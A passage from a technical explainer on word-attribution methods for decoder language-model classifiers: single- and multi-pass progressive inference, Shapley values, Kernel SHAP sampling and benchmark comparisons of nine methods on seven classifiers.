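The choice of baseline affects only the first feature's score. A baseline of 0.8 instead of 0 would change the score of "Dull" from −1.5 to −2.3. This hardly matters for a long review divided into sentences, but in a short tweet it could change which word ranks first.

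### A prefix as a masked text

To connect SP-PI with Shapley values, Kariyappa and colleagues interpret each intermediate prediction as an approximation of the classifier's output on a masked text. For example, the logit after "Dull start." approximates the output on a full-length review in which a mask token replaces every later token. The approximation can be inexact because, on the masked review, the classifier would predict from the last mask token, after processing all the others. They note that the error can vary with the position, the length of the text and the model, and they list it among the method's limitations.

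SP-PI can do without this interpretation. If the classifier normally predicts from the last token of the text, the causal mask makes each score exactly the difference between its outputs on two prefixes. The approximation matters when one compares the scores with Shapley values computed by masking words. (Whether a classifier's output on an unfinished text means much is a separate problem, and it affects SP-PI under either interpretation.)

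### One order out of many

For 200 words, a Shapley value averages over about $10^{375}$ orders, and SP-PI uses one of them.

The phrase "not good" shows how this can affect an explanation. Suppose the "positive" logit is 0 for no text, −0.5 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for "not good".

| Order | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" (SP-PI) | −0.5 | −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0 | −1.5 |
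| "good", then "not" | −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

SP-PI scores "good" as more negative than "not". This accurately records how the logit changed as the model read the phrase, since it fell by 1 at "good". But it badly understates the effect of "not", whose removal would raise the logit by 3.5. If the logit had been 0 after "not", "not" would score 0 and "good" would score the full −1.5. In general, a word's SP-PI score excludes any effect that appears only once a later word is read. The last word has no later words to interact with, so its score always equals the effect of removing it.

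Treating "not good" as a single feature gives it an attribution of −1.5 and avoids the odd result, but the explanation no longer shows the negation. The problem remains with word features, which Kariyappa and colleagues used for five of their seven classifiers. They acknowledge that SP-PI's attributions are worse than Shapley values because it considers only one coalition per feature, though it did well in their tests against other methods that need little computation.

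Feng and colleagues also tried the opposite order. TDD-backward starts from the last token alone and adds the earlier ones one at a time. It needs a separate run for each starting point, because a text that begins elsewhere gives every position a different vector. On "not good" it would produce the second row of the table, and adding the forward and backward scores, as their two-way version does, would give exactly twice the Shapley values. (This holds only for two features. In a longer text, two orders are still a tiny share of the total.)

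They compared the variants on short grammatical prompts with five decoders, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using two measures of faithfulness. The forward version lost to the two-way version in all ten comparisons and to the backward version in nine. Left-to-right order therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, at least for next-word prediction with models of that generation. The next word in such prompts often depends on a word near the end, as "drivers" depends on "those" in "Joel complains about those drivers", so the result may not carry over to reviews.

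### Shapley values that respect an order

SP-PI is an extreme case of a known family of scores. Frye and colleagues define asymmetric Shapley values by allowing some orders to count more than others:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^{\pi})\bigr].$$

The sum runs over all orders $\pi$, the weights $w(\pi)$ are non-negative and sum to one, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in $\pi$, and $v$ is the model's output on a coalition. Equal weights of $1/n!$ give ordinary Shapley values. Putting all the weight on the order of the text, with intermediate predictions as $v$, gives SP-PI.

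For any choice of weights, the scores satisfy three of the four axioms behind Shapley values: they sum to the total change, combine linearly across models, and are zero for a feature that never affects the output. An order-respecting score violates the fourth axiom, symmetry, which requires equal scores for two features that carry the same information. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word alone raises the logit from 0 to 3 and adding the other has no further effect. Each word has a Shapley value of 1.5, but SP-PI gives 3 to whichever comes first and 0 to the other.

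Frye and colleagues saw this in a recurrent network that detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When they put all the weight on time order, the scores fell by a factor of roughly 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity, so the early steps got more credit because they came first. Under SP-PI, the opening sentences of a long review that repeats its verdict should similarly get most of the credit.

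These time-ordered scores still measured how much each step added to the steps before it. When Frye and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each opening stretch of the recordings, the running total of the scores closely followed the accuracy of those classifiers. The scores couldn't show how well the model would do without the first 25 steps, which may well be more useful to know when a classifier has made a mistake.

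Frye and colleagues justify unequal weights by causation in the data. In their census example, age and sex come before education because they can influence it and not the reverse. This argument is harder to make for text, because the words of a review mostly have a common cause, the reviewer's opinion, which is also what the classifier predicts. *cc-Shapley* (2026) reports that a modified form of asymmetric Shapley values is sensitive to intermediate variables when the outcome causes the features, as it does here. So the main reasons to use SP-PI's order are that it takes little computation and that it shows how the prediction developed along the text, if that is of interest.

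Asymmetric values normally take more work than SP-PI. In *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, the user specifies a partial causal order, which can leave many complete orders possible. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) develops efficient ways to count or sample these orders. SP-PI permits only one order, so it doesn't need this step.

### The same subtraction in recurrent networks

Researchers used this kind of subtraction before decoder-only classifiers were common. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, worked with LSTMs, recurrent networks that process one word at a time and carry a memory vector $c$ forward. At each word, a forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep. One of their scores for word $j$ is

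$$\beta_j = \exp\bigl(W\,[\,o_T \odot (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1})\,]\bigr),$$

where $W$ is the head's row for the class and $o_T$ is the output gate at the last word, which controls how much of each memory entry reaches the output. The product of these scores is the exponential of the final logit, so their logarithms sum to the logit itself. Unlike SP-PI, the formula applies the final output gate to every earlier memory, so its terms are not changes between predictions that the network would actually have made.

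Murdoch and Szlam found these scores noisy, with many irrelevant words marked as important. They attributed this to the forget gates, which can erase a large change that a word made to the memory, while the subtraction still counts that change in full. They built a corrected score that multiplies each contribution by the later forget gates. To compare the two scores, they collected the phrases that each ranked highest and classified texts by searching for those phrases. On Yelp reviews, accuracy was 86.5% with the corrected score, 81.2% with the plain subtraction and 65.0% with a gradient method, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM itself. On shorter film-review sentences, the plain subtraction did slightly better than the corrected score, with 77.4% against 76.2%.

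Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, describe a "naive" method that applies SP-PI's formula to a recurrent network. It scores a word as $W_c(h_t - h_{t-1})$, the change in the class logit between consecutive hidden vectors. They consider the method severely flawed, again because it ignores forgetting.

Suppose a network's memory is a single number. The word "fun" sets it to 2, and at "tedious" the network keeps a quarter of the old value and adds −1, which leaves −0.5. The subtraction gives "fun" +2 and "tedious" −2.5. The corrected method of Du and colleagues counts only the part of each word's contribution that remains at the end, so "fun" gets +0.5 and "tedious" −1. Both pairs sum to −0.5, the final memory value. The score of −2.5 correctly describes the drop at "tedious", but 1.5 of that drop comes from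 discarding most of what "fun" had contributed.

Du and colleagues tested this on 142 film-review texts made of two parts joined by "but". They deleted the part with the higher score and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. In an LSTM, it fell by 0.207 with the naive scores and by 0.318 with the corrected ones. With LIME, a widely used perturbation method, it fell by 0.188, about as much as with the naive scores.

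Their correction doesn't transfer to a transformer, which has no forget gate or other single factor that measures how much of the previous position's vector is kept. But the same problem can occur. If the last position of "fun but tedious" gives little weight to "fun", SP-PI still leaves "fun" with its original credit and attributes the loss of its contribution to the later words.

Work on time series offers a partial remedy. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) scores an observation by how well it explains the shift in a model's prediction from one time step to the next, an idea close to SP-PI's. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) extends this to the predictions at several later steps, so an observation with a delayed effect can still get credit. According to *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*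 (2026), both methods replace the observation with a plausible alternative drawn from a trained generator. A version for text might replace "not" with "very" and compare the predictions at "good". This would credit "not" properly but require another run of the model for every replacement.

### Texts that contain a question

Order matters most when one part of the input determines how the rest should be interpreted. One of Kariyappa and colleagues' classifiers, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, classifies an assertion as consistent or inconsistent with a document. If the document came first, the model would make every intermediate prediction within it before processing the assertion. The logit might drift a little with the topic and then jump by 3 at the assertion. SP-PI would attribute nearly all of the change to the assertion and show almost nothing about which sentence of the document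 supported or contradicted it.

They therefore put the assertion first. Each intermediate prediction is then about the assertion, given the part of the document read so far, and a sentence that contradicts the assertion can lower the logit at the point where that sentence appears. Likewise, in a prompt, an instruction such as "Is this review positive?" has to come before the review for the intermediate predictions to be answers to it.

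This layout may reduce accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave reading-comprehension questions with four answer options to 21 decoder-only models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the question and options first, almost the same as with no passage. The order made practically no difference for encoders. They attribute the gap to the causal mask, which prevents the options' vectors from using a passage that comes after them. When they also blocked the options' vectors from using the passage in passage-first prompts, accuracy fell to 42.5%.

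Those models answered from prompts, without fine-tuning for the task. A fine-tuned classifier can learn to compare each sentence of the document with an assertion it has already read, so it may lose much less accuracy. Kariyappa and colleagues report 86.2% accuracy for their classifier with the assertion first but give no figure for the reverse order, so the accuracy lost by putting the assertion first is unknown.

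Repeating part of the input can recover some accuracy, but it makes SP-PI harder to interpret. Ok and Lee gained 8.2 points by repeating the options after the passage. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated whole prompts for seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found significant gains in 47 of 70 tests and no significant losses. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept most of the benefit by repeating only the least predictable tokens, in tests that included the newer Gemma 4. But each word in a repeated text has two positions and therefore two SP-PI scores. By the second copy, the model has already processed every word once, so a change in the logit there no longer measures the effect of new text.

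## Combining intermediate predictions from many masked copies of the text

SP-PI scores each word only in the context of the words before it. Shapley values also require the model's output on subsets of words with gaps, such as the first and third words of a review without the second. Multi-pass progressive inference (MP-PI), Kariyappa and colleagues' other method, gets these outputs by masking some of the words and reading the prediction at every position of the masked text. It repeats this with different masks, then passes the results to Kernel SHAP, an established way to estimate Shapley values.

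### Shapley values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced Kernel SHAP, which finds Shapley values by regression instead of by averaging over orders. It fits a simple model in which every visible feature adds a fixed amount to the output:

$$g(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i.$$

The amounts $\phi_i$ are the scores. Kernel SHAP chooses them to minimise a weighted squared error:

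$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} w(S)\,\bigl[f(x_S) - g(S)\bigr]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of coalitions of the same size as $S$. For the empty coalition and the full text, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so $g$ must match the model exactly for both. Therefore, $\phi_0$ is the output with no features, and the scores sum to the total change in output. Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting scores are exactly the Shapley values when the sum covers all coalitions.

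In the earlier example, the model outputs 1 with neither U nor V, 3 with U alone, 2 with V alone and 6 with both. The infinite weights fix $\phi_0$ at 1 and the sum of the two scores at 5. A score of 2 for U would exactly fit the output for U alone, and a score of 1 for V would exactly fit the output for V alone. These scores add up to only 3, and since both coalitions have the same weight, the regression splits the missing 2 equally, giving 3 for U and 2 for V, as before.

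A 200-word review has too many coalitions to run them all, so in practice Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to $w(S)$ and weights the samples equally. With four features, each coalition of one or three features has a weight of 1/4 and each coalition of two has a weight of 1/8. There are four coalitions of one feature, six of two and four of three, so the total weights are 1, 3/4 and 1, and the probabilities of drawing sizes 1, 2 and 3 are 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. In general, the probability of drawing size $i$ is proportional to $1/(i(n-i))$, which Kariyappa and colleagues call the Shapley distribution. It favours very small and very large coalitions.

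Covert and Lee showed in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) that the estimates converge to the true Shapley values as the sample grows. In their test on census data, nearly all of the error came from random variation between samples rather than bias. They also reduced this variation by pairing each sampled coalition with its complement.

The sample can still take a lot of computation, because each coalition requires one run of the model. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measures how 100 adjectives affect the answers of language models, used 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 runs per model. That was enough to identify the adjectives with large effects, but the scores of those with middling effects were noisier.

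### Many coalitions from one run

MP-PI gets several coalitions from each run. For example, if a mask keeps words 1, 3 and 4 of the six-word review "Dull start but a wonderful ending", the classifier reads "Dull ... but a ... ...", because Kariyappa and colleagues replace hidden words with "...". The middle columns of the table show what each intermediate prediction represents.

| Position | Mask {1, 3, 4}: text so far | Coalition | Mask {1, 3, 4, 5, 6}: text so far | Coalition |
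|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dull | {1} | Dull | {1} |
| 2 | Dull ... | {1} again | Dull ... | {1} again |
| 3 | Dull ... but | {1, 3} | Dull ... but | {1, 3} |
| 4 | Dull ... but a | {1, 3, 4} | Dull ... but a | {1, 3, 4} |
| 5 | Dull ... but a ... | {1, 3, 4} again | Dull ... but a wonderful | {1, 3, 4, 5} |
| 6 | Dull ... but a ... ... | {1, 3, 4} again | Dull ... but a wonderful ending | {1, 3, 4, 5, 6} |

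The first mask yields three different coalitions. Making words 5 and 6 visible as well yields five at the same cost, and nothing is lost, since the first four predictions don't depend on what comes later. MP-PI therefore always keeps every word after the last one that the mask selected. The full procedure is:

1. Draw a mask at random and make all words after its last selected word visible.
2. Replace the hidden words with "..." and run the classifier once.
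3. Read the logit of the explained class at the end of each feature, and record which features were visible up to that point.
4. Keep one prediction for each distinct coalition.
5. After a fixed number of runs, fit the Kernel SHAP regression to everything recorded.

Kariyappa and colleagues allow $2n$ runs for a text of $n$ words, or 400 runs for a 200-word review. Ordinary Kernel SHAP evaluates 400 coalitions in those runs, while MP-PI evaluates about 40,000 if the masks leave half of the words visible on average.

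These are less informative than 40,000 independent coalitions, because the coalitions from one run are nested. All five in the example contain "Dull" and none contains "start", so this run can't show what difference "start" makes. Measuring that requires other masks, and the number of runs limits how many different masks there are.

### Choosing the masks

Suppose that one draws masks for a four-word text from the Shapley distribution. On average, eleven masks include four of size 1, three of size 2 and four of size 3. Without the extra words at the end, every run yields a coalition of size 1, seven of the eleven runs yield one of size 2, and only four yield one of size 3. The regression would then receive too many small coalitions. The extra words reduce the distortion but don't remove it:

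| Coalition size | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley distribution | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| Obtained without the extra words | 50% | 32% | 18% |
| Obtained with the extra words | 39% | 35% | 26% |

(The last row leaves out the full text, which some runs also yield.)

No choice of masks could match the first row exactly. A run reaches size 3 only after passing through sizes 1 and 2, so larger coalitions can never be more common than smaller ones. But the Shapley distribution has more coalitions of size 3 than of size 2, and with four or more features it always rises again towards the largest sizes.

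Besides the problem with size, coalitions of the same size appear at different rates. The coalition containing only word 1 appears whenever word 1 is visible, which happens in half of these runs. The coalition containing only word 4 appears only when the first three words are all hidden, which happens in one run out of eleven. A correct sample would contain both equally often.

Kariyappa and colleagues therefore describe each distribution as a matrix with one row for each coalition size $i$ and one column for each possible last visible feature $j$. The entries of the target matrix are

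$$P^*_{ij} = P^*_i\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{i-1}}{\binom{n}{i}},$$

where $P^*_i$ is the Shapley probability of size $i$. With four features, take coalitions of size 2 whose last feature is 3. Size 2 has a probability of 3/11. Of the six pairs, two end with feature 3, namely {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The entry is 3/11 × 2/6 = 1/11.

The next step is to work out which coalitions each mask yields. Let $P^{\dagger}_{kl\mid ij}$ be the probability that a coalition picked at random from a run has size $k$ and last feature $l$, given that the mask originally had size $i$ and last feature $j$. If $i = 2$ and $j = 3$ again, the mask is {1, 3} or {2, 3} with equal probability, and adding word 4 makes it {1, 3, 4} or {2, 3, 4}. Only {1, 3, 4} yields the coalition {1}, which is one of its three coalitions, so the probability of picking {1} is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

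The formula printed by Kariyappa and colleagues gives 1/3 for this case, because it counts masks in which feature 3 need not be selected. For coalitions that end before feature $j$, the correct count leads to

$$P^{\dagger}_{kl\mid ij} = \frac{\binom{l-1}{k-1}\binom{j-l-1}{i-k-1}}{\binom{j-1}{i-1}\,(i+n-j)}.$$

The last factor in the denominator is the number of coalitions the run produces. Each coalition that ends at feature $j$ or later has probability one divided by this number.

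If the masks have distribution $P'$, the resulting coalitions have distribution $P^D = P'P^{\dagger}$. Kariyappa and colleagues choose the non-negative $P'$ that minimises the distance between $P^D$ and $P^*$. The solution depends only on the number of features, so one can compute it once for each length and reuse it for every text and classifier.

Since an exact match is impossible, each coalition in the regression also gets the weight $P^*/P^D$. Based on size alone, the coalitions of size 3 in the table's last row would get a weight of about 1.4, and those of size 2 about 0.8. The calculation of $P^D$ gives every run the same total influence, but the regression pools all coalitions, so runs with more coalitions have more influence. Dividing each weight by the number of coalitions in its run would correct this.

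### The effect of the optimised masks

Kariyappa and colleagues compared their optimised masks with masks drawn directly from the Shapley distribution. They used two tests that start from a fully masked text, reveal its features one by one, and measure the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The activation study reveals the highest-scoring features first, so a larger area is better. The inverse activation study reveals the lowest-scoring features first, so a smaller area is better.

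| Dataset | Activation, optimised | Activation, Shapley | Inverse, optimised | Inverse, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.9697 | 0.9696 | 0.6128 | 0.6263 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 0.9562 | 0.9461 | 0.4261 | 0.4307 |
| AG News | 0.8669 | 0.8758 | 0.5957 | 0.5958 |
| Twitter finance | 0.8470 | 0.8560 | 0.6700 | 0.6842 |
| Twitter sentiment | 0.8866 | 0.8843 | 0.2733 | 0.2779 |
| Twitter emotion | 0.9320 | 0.9292 | 0.2144 | 0.2242 |
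| TrueTeacher (assertions and documents) | 0.9210 | 0.9198 | 0.3545 | 0.3702 |

The optimised masks scored better than plain Shapley masks on five of seven datasets in the activation study and on all seven in the inverse study. The differences are small, at most 0.016, and each is smaller than the 95% margin of error that Kariyappa and colleagues report for MP-PI's average score on that dataset. The consistent result in the inverse study is some evidence that the effect is real, but not that it would matter much to a user. MP-PI's advantage over Kernel SHAP doesn't depend on the optimised masks, since the version with plain Shapley masks also scored better than Kernel SHAP on every dataset in both studies. On SST-2, the MP-PI scores in the paper's main comparison are those of the plain version.

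A later result suggests why imitating the Shapley distribution may help so little. The weights in Kernel SHAP's regression define the right answer, but one can sample coalitions differently and correct for it. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities heuristic. Their method samples all coalition sizes equally often and adjusts the weights to match. The number of runs it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and its error was about half that of the optimised Kernel SHAP in the widely used SHAP library.

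An MP-PI run that hides few words yields one coalition of almost every size, so it comes close to sampling all sizes equally. But such runs yield almost the same prefixes each time. Hiding more words makes the coalitions more varied but leaves fewer large ones, so a better choice of masks would have to balance variety against even coverage of sizes.

### How close the scores come to Shapley values

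To check whether MP-PI approximates Shapley values, Kariyappa and colleagues compared its scores with those of Kernel SHAP at a budget of $16n$ runs, or 3,200 for a 200-word review. They plotted the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores for each text and described it as high for most datasets, but didn't give averages.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional, and it depends mostly on the largest scores. For example, if one method scores four words −1.5, −0.3, 2.5 and 0.5, and another scores them −1.5, 0.3, 2.5 and −0.5, the similarity is 0.92 even though the methods disagree about whether two of the words helped or hurt. A high value therefore shows that the methods agree on the most important words, which is often what a reader wants to know, but they may still disagree about the rest.

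Kariyappa and colleagues give two reasons why the scores differ from Shapley values, one of which is that the coalitions within a run are correlated. The correlation makes the scores noisier, but the noise averages out over many runs if the weights are correct.

The other reason is that words can be absent in two different ways in MP-PI, which more runs would not change. In "Dull ... but", "start" is absent because "..." has replaced it, while "a wonderful ending" is absent because the model has not read it yet. For the same coalition, Kernel SHAP would run the classifier on "Dull ... but ... ... ..." and use the output at the end. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on the function that supplies the outputs for the regression. Even with unlimited runs, MP-PI would give Shapley values for a different function from the usual one, namely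 the classifier's output on a text that stops after its last visible word.

(This assumes that MP-PI keeps the first prediction for each coalition. Kariyappa and colleagues don't specify which of the duplicates to keep. If it kept the last one, the output for {1} would depend on how many times "..." happened to follow "Dull".)

The difference can favour some positions over others. Suppose that each "..." lowers the "positive" logit by 0.1 and that the words themselves have no effect. In a four-word text, Kernel SHAP gives every word a score of +0.1, because showing a word removes one "...". That is misleading, but equally so for all words. MP-PI's scores would approach these values:

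| | First word | Second word | Third word | Fourth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| MP-PI | +0.075 | +0.042 | −0.008 | −0.108 |

The fourth word gets a negative score because the model reads an ellipsis for each hidden word before reaching it. If only the first word was visible before, adding the fourth changes the text from one word to "word ... ... word", and the fourth word's score includes the effect of both ellipses. In a 200-word text, the last word would get −0.49. Real classifiers probably don't react to "..." so regularly, and the high cosine similarities suggest that the effect is usually modest. But an ellipsis in a review can convey disappointment, so it isn't a neutral replacement for a hidden word.

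Decoders have no token that clearly means "missing". Madsen and colleagues can use a mask token because their diffusion model is trained to fill in positions marked with it.

Another option is to leave the hidden words in place and block attention to them. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared this with replacing the words with random tokens when explaining next-word predictions. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2, random tokens gave slightly less faithful explanations but didn't change the ranking of the explanation methods. In MP-PI, blocking attention would make a hidden word much more like an unread one, since in both cases the later predictions couldn't use it.

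Deleting the hidden words would go further. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this to explain generated text. If MP-PI did the same, the classifier would read "Dull but a wonderful ending". As with the prefixes in SP-PI, the prediction after "but" would normally equal the classifier's output for the text "Dull but". The two kinds of absence would then be the same, and there would be no duplicate coalitions to filter. But deletion joins words that were not neighbours and often leaves ungrammatical text. It can also leave fluent text with the opposite meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "not good".

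### Other ways to reduce the cost

Most other recent work on this problem still runs the model separately for each coalition but tries to use fewer coalitions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first score large units such as sentences, then split only the most important ones into phrases or words. With a leave-one-out method, a review of 20 ten-word sentences would take 20 runs for the sentences and 30 for the words of the top three, instead of 200 for all the words. However, this approach can miss an important word in a sentence that scored low as a whole.

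*llmSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley values within a window that slides along the text. A one-word window is equivalent to leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives the full Shapley values. For 200 words and a window of five, there are 196 window positions with 32 coalitions each, or 6,272. Neighbouring windows share many coalitions, so storing the results, as *llmSHAP* does, would leave 3,152 different ones to run, still about eight times MP-PI's budget. The method also never hides two words together unless both fit in the same window.

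An older method, *TextGenSHAP* (2023), saves time when generating an answer by first checking whether the model would repeat an answer it gave to a similar masked input. This doesn't help with a classifier with an added head, which doesn't generate an answer.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) trains a set of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs on masked texts, then calculates the scores from the trees. The trees can also capture interactions between words, such as that between "not" and "good", which Kernel SHAP's linear model can't represent. The method needs about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor, SPEX, but for a text of 256 words the experiments still used between 4,096 and 16,384 masks, compared with 512 for MP-PI. The decoders tested, Llama 3 and 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, answered questions, and the only text classifier was an encoder.

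Butler and colleagues also cite a finding that Shapley values can predict a model's output on randomly masked texts less accurately than a constant guess. Estimating the Shapley values more accurately would not fix this, because the error comes from adding up one fixed score per word when the words interact.

Trees can still help when only the Shapley values are needed. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) calculates exact values for the trees, then uses the same sampled coalitions to estimate and correct the trees' errors. For single features, this correction reliably improved the estimates. Trees can learn from any list of coalitions and outputs, including the one MP-PI collects, so the two approaches could be combined. The correction would need more care, because it requires knowing each coalition's sampling probability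 and its error analysis assumes independent draws.

The largest reported reduction in computation for a decoder comes from training a second network to predict the Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. The second network takes the hidden vectors from the model's middle layer and outputs a score for each part of the image and question. Explaining one answer from Qwen3-VL-8B took 0.13 seconds and two runs of the model, compared with 23.4 seconds for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 coalitions.

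Its results had a correlation of about 0.99 with Kernel SHAP's, but this was for a summary score that combines the averages for text and image, which can be accurate even if the scores of individual words are not. The network also has to learn from Kernel SHAP estimates, and each coalition used in those estimates requires a full run of the model. This training is worthwhile for explaining many predictions of the same model. MP-PI needs no training, so it is better suited to explaining a few reviews or a classifier that changes often.

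## A comparison of nine methods on seven classifiers

Kariyappa and colleagues compared SP-PI and MP-PI with six existing attribution methods and with random scores. The nine methods had to explain seven classifiers:

| Dataset | Classes | Model | Accuracy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 94.1% | Sentences |
| SST-2 film reviews | 2 | GPT-2, 355 million | 92.0% | Words |
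| AG News | 4 | Llama-2, 7 billion | 95.0% | Words |
| Twitter finance | 3 | Llama-2, 7 billion | 91.1% | Words |
| Twitter sentiment | 3 | GPT-2, 124 million | 68.2% | Words |
| Twitter emotion | 4 | GPT-2, 124 million | 80.3% | Words |
| TrueTeacher (assertions and documents) | 2 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 86.2% | Sentences |

They downloaded the first two classifiers from Hugging Face and trained the other five themselves. They drew 500 texts at random from each test set. Every method explained the score of the correct class, even when the classifier predicted another class. SP-PI, MP-PI and Kernel SHAP can score whole words or sentences directly. For the other methods, they combined the scores of the tokens in each word or sentence.

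### How the two studies work

The comparison uses the same activation and inverse activation studies as the test of MP-PI's masks. The activation study reveals the features with the highest scores first. If a method has found the features that support the correct class, the probability of that class rises early, so the area under the probability curve is large. The inverse study reveals the features with the lowest scores first. These should oppose the class and keep its probability down, so a smaller area is better.

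For example, suppose the review "Dull start. Wonderful ending." has word scores of −1.5, −0.3, +2.5 and +0.5, and the correct class is "positive". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each visible word adds its score to the "positive" logit and the "negative" logit stays at 0. The activation study reveals "Wonderful", "ending", "start" and "Dull", in that order, and the inverse study reveals them in the opposite order.

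| Visible words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation study | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Inverse study | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

(The areas come from joining the points with straight lines and giving the whole text a length of 1.)

Both curves must start at 0.50 and end at 0.77, so no method could reach an area of 1 or 0 on this review. No other order would do better than these two, because at every step the visible words have the highest or lowest possible total. In real texts, words interact, and the best possible area is unknown. The studies use only the ranking of the words, so scores of −15, −3, +25 and +5 would produce the same curves.

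The activation curve rises above its final value because the classifier is more confident while "Dull" is hidden. The same thing happens in the real data with the Twitter sentiment classifier. It is right about 68% of the time, so its average probability for the correct class on complete tweets can't be much above 0.84, even if it is certain whenever it is right. MP-PI's activation area on this dataset is 0.887, so the classifier gives the correct class a higher probability, on average, on the partial tweets built from MP-PI's rankings than on the complete ones.

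SP-PI can do worse in these studies because it relies on a single order. In the earlier "not good" example, SP-PI gave "good" the lower score. The activation study would therefore reveal "not" first, although "good" alone gives a much higher logit, and the inverse study would have the opposite error.

When two words carry the same information, such as "superb" and "wonderful", SP-PI gives all the credit to the first and a score of 0 to the second. This doesn't worsen its result in the activation study, where revealing the first word is enough, but it does in the inverse study, where the second word is revealed early and the logit jumps.

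### The scores

The first table gives the areas for the activation study, where higher is better. Cost is the number of passes needed beyond the one that makes the prediction, and $n$ is the number of features. The two datasets with Llama-2 classifiers, AG News and Twitter finance, come first.

| Method | Cost | AG News | Finance | IMDB | SST-2 | Sentiment | Emotion | TrueTeacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
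| Random scores | 0 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.583 | 0.624 | 0.699 |
| Last-layer attention | 0 | 0.855 | 0.808 | 0.873 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.715 | 0.781 |
| SP-PI | 0 | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.951 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GAE | 1 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.916 | 0.863 | 0.687 | 0.792 | 0.829 |
| Input × gradient | 1 | 0.772 | 0.806 | 0.903 | 0.811 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.833 |
| LRP with frozen weights | 1 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.901 | 0.826 | 0.648 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
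| Integrated gradients | 2n | 0.755 | 0.791 | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.739 | 0.832 | 0.826 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2n | 0.778 | 0.821 | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.816 | 0.871 | 0.811 |
| MP-PI | 2n | **0.867** | **0.847** | **0.970** | **0.946** | **0.887** | **0.929** | **0.921** |

In the inverse study, lower is better:

| Method | AG News | Finance | IMDB | SST-2 | Sentiment | Emotion | TrueTeacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
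| Random scores | 0.758 | 0.761 | 0.863 | 0.735 | 0.595 | 0.638 | 0.671 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.620 | 0.743 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.557 | 0.539 | 0.556 |
| SP-PI | 0.692 | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.653 | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.455 |
| GAE | 0.688 | 0.737 | 0.761 | 0.603 | 0.513 | 0.412 | 0.476 |
| Input × gradient | 0.697 | 0.743 | 0.793 | 0.671 | 0.529 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| LRP with frozen weights | 0.698 | 0.741 | 0.795 | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.423 | 0.468 |
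| Integrated gradients | 0.779 | 0.761 | 0.815 | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.361 | 0.554 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.734 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.533 | 0.348 | 0.337 | 0.547 |
| MP-PI | **0.596** | **0.684** | **0.613** | **0.431** | **0.273** | **0.214** | **0.355** |

MP-PI has the best area on every dataset in both studies. On TrueTeacher, its activation area is 0.921 against 0.811 for Kernel SHAP, which uses the same number of passes.

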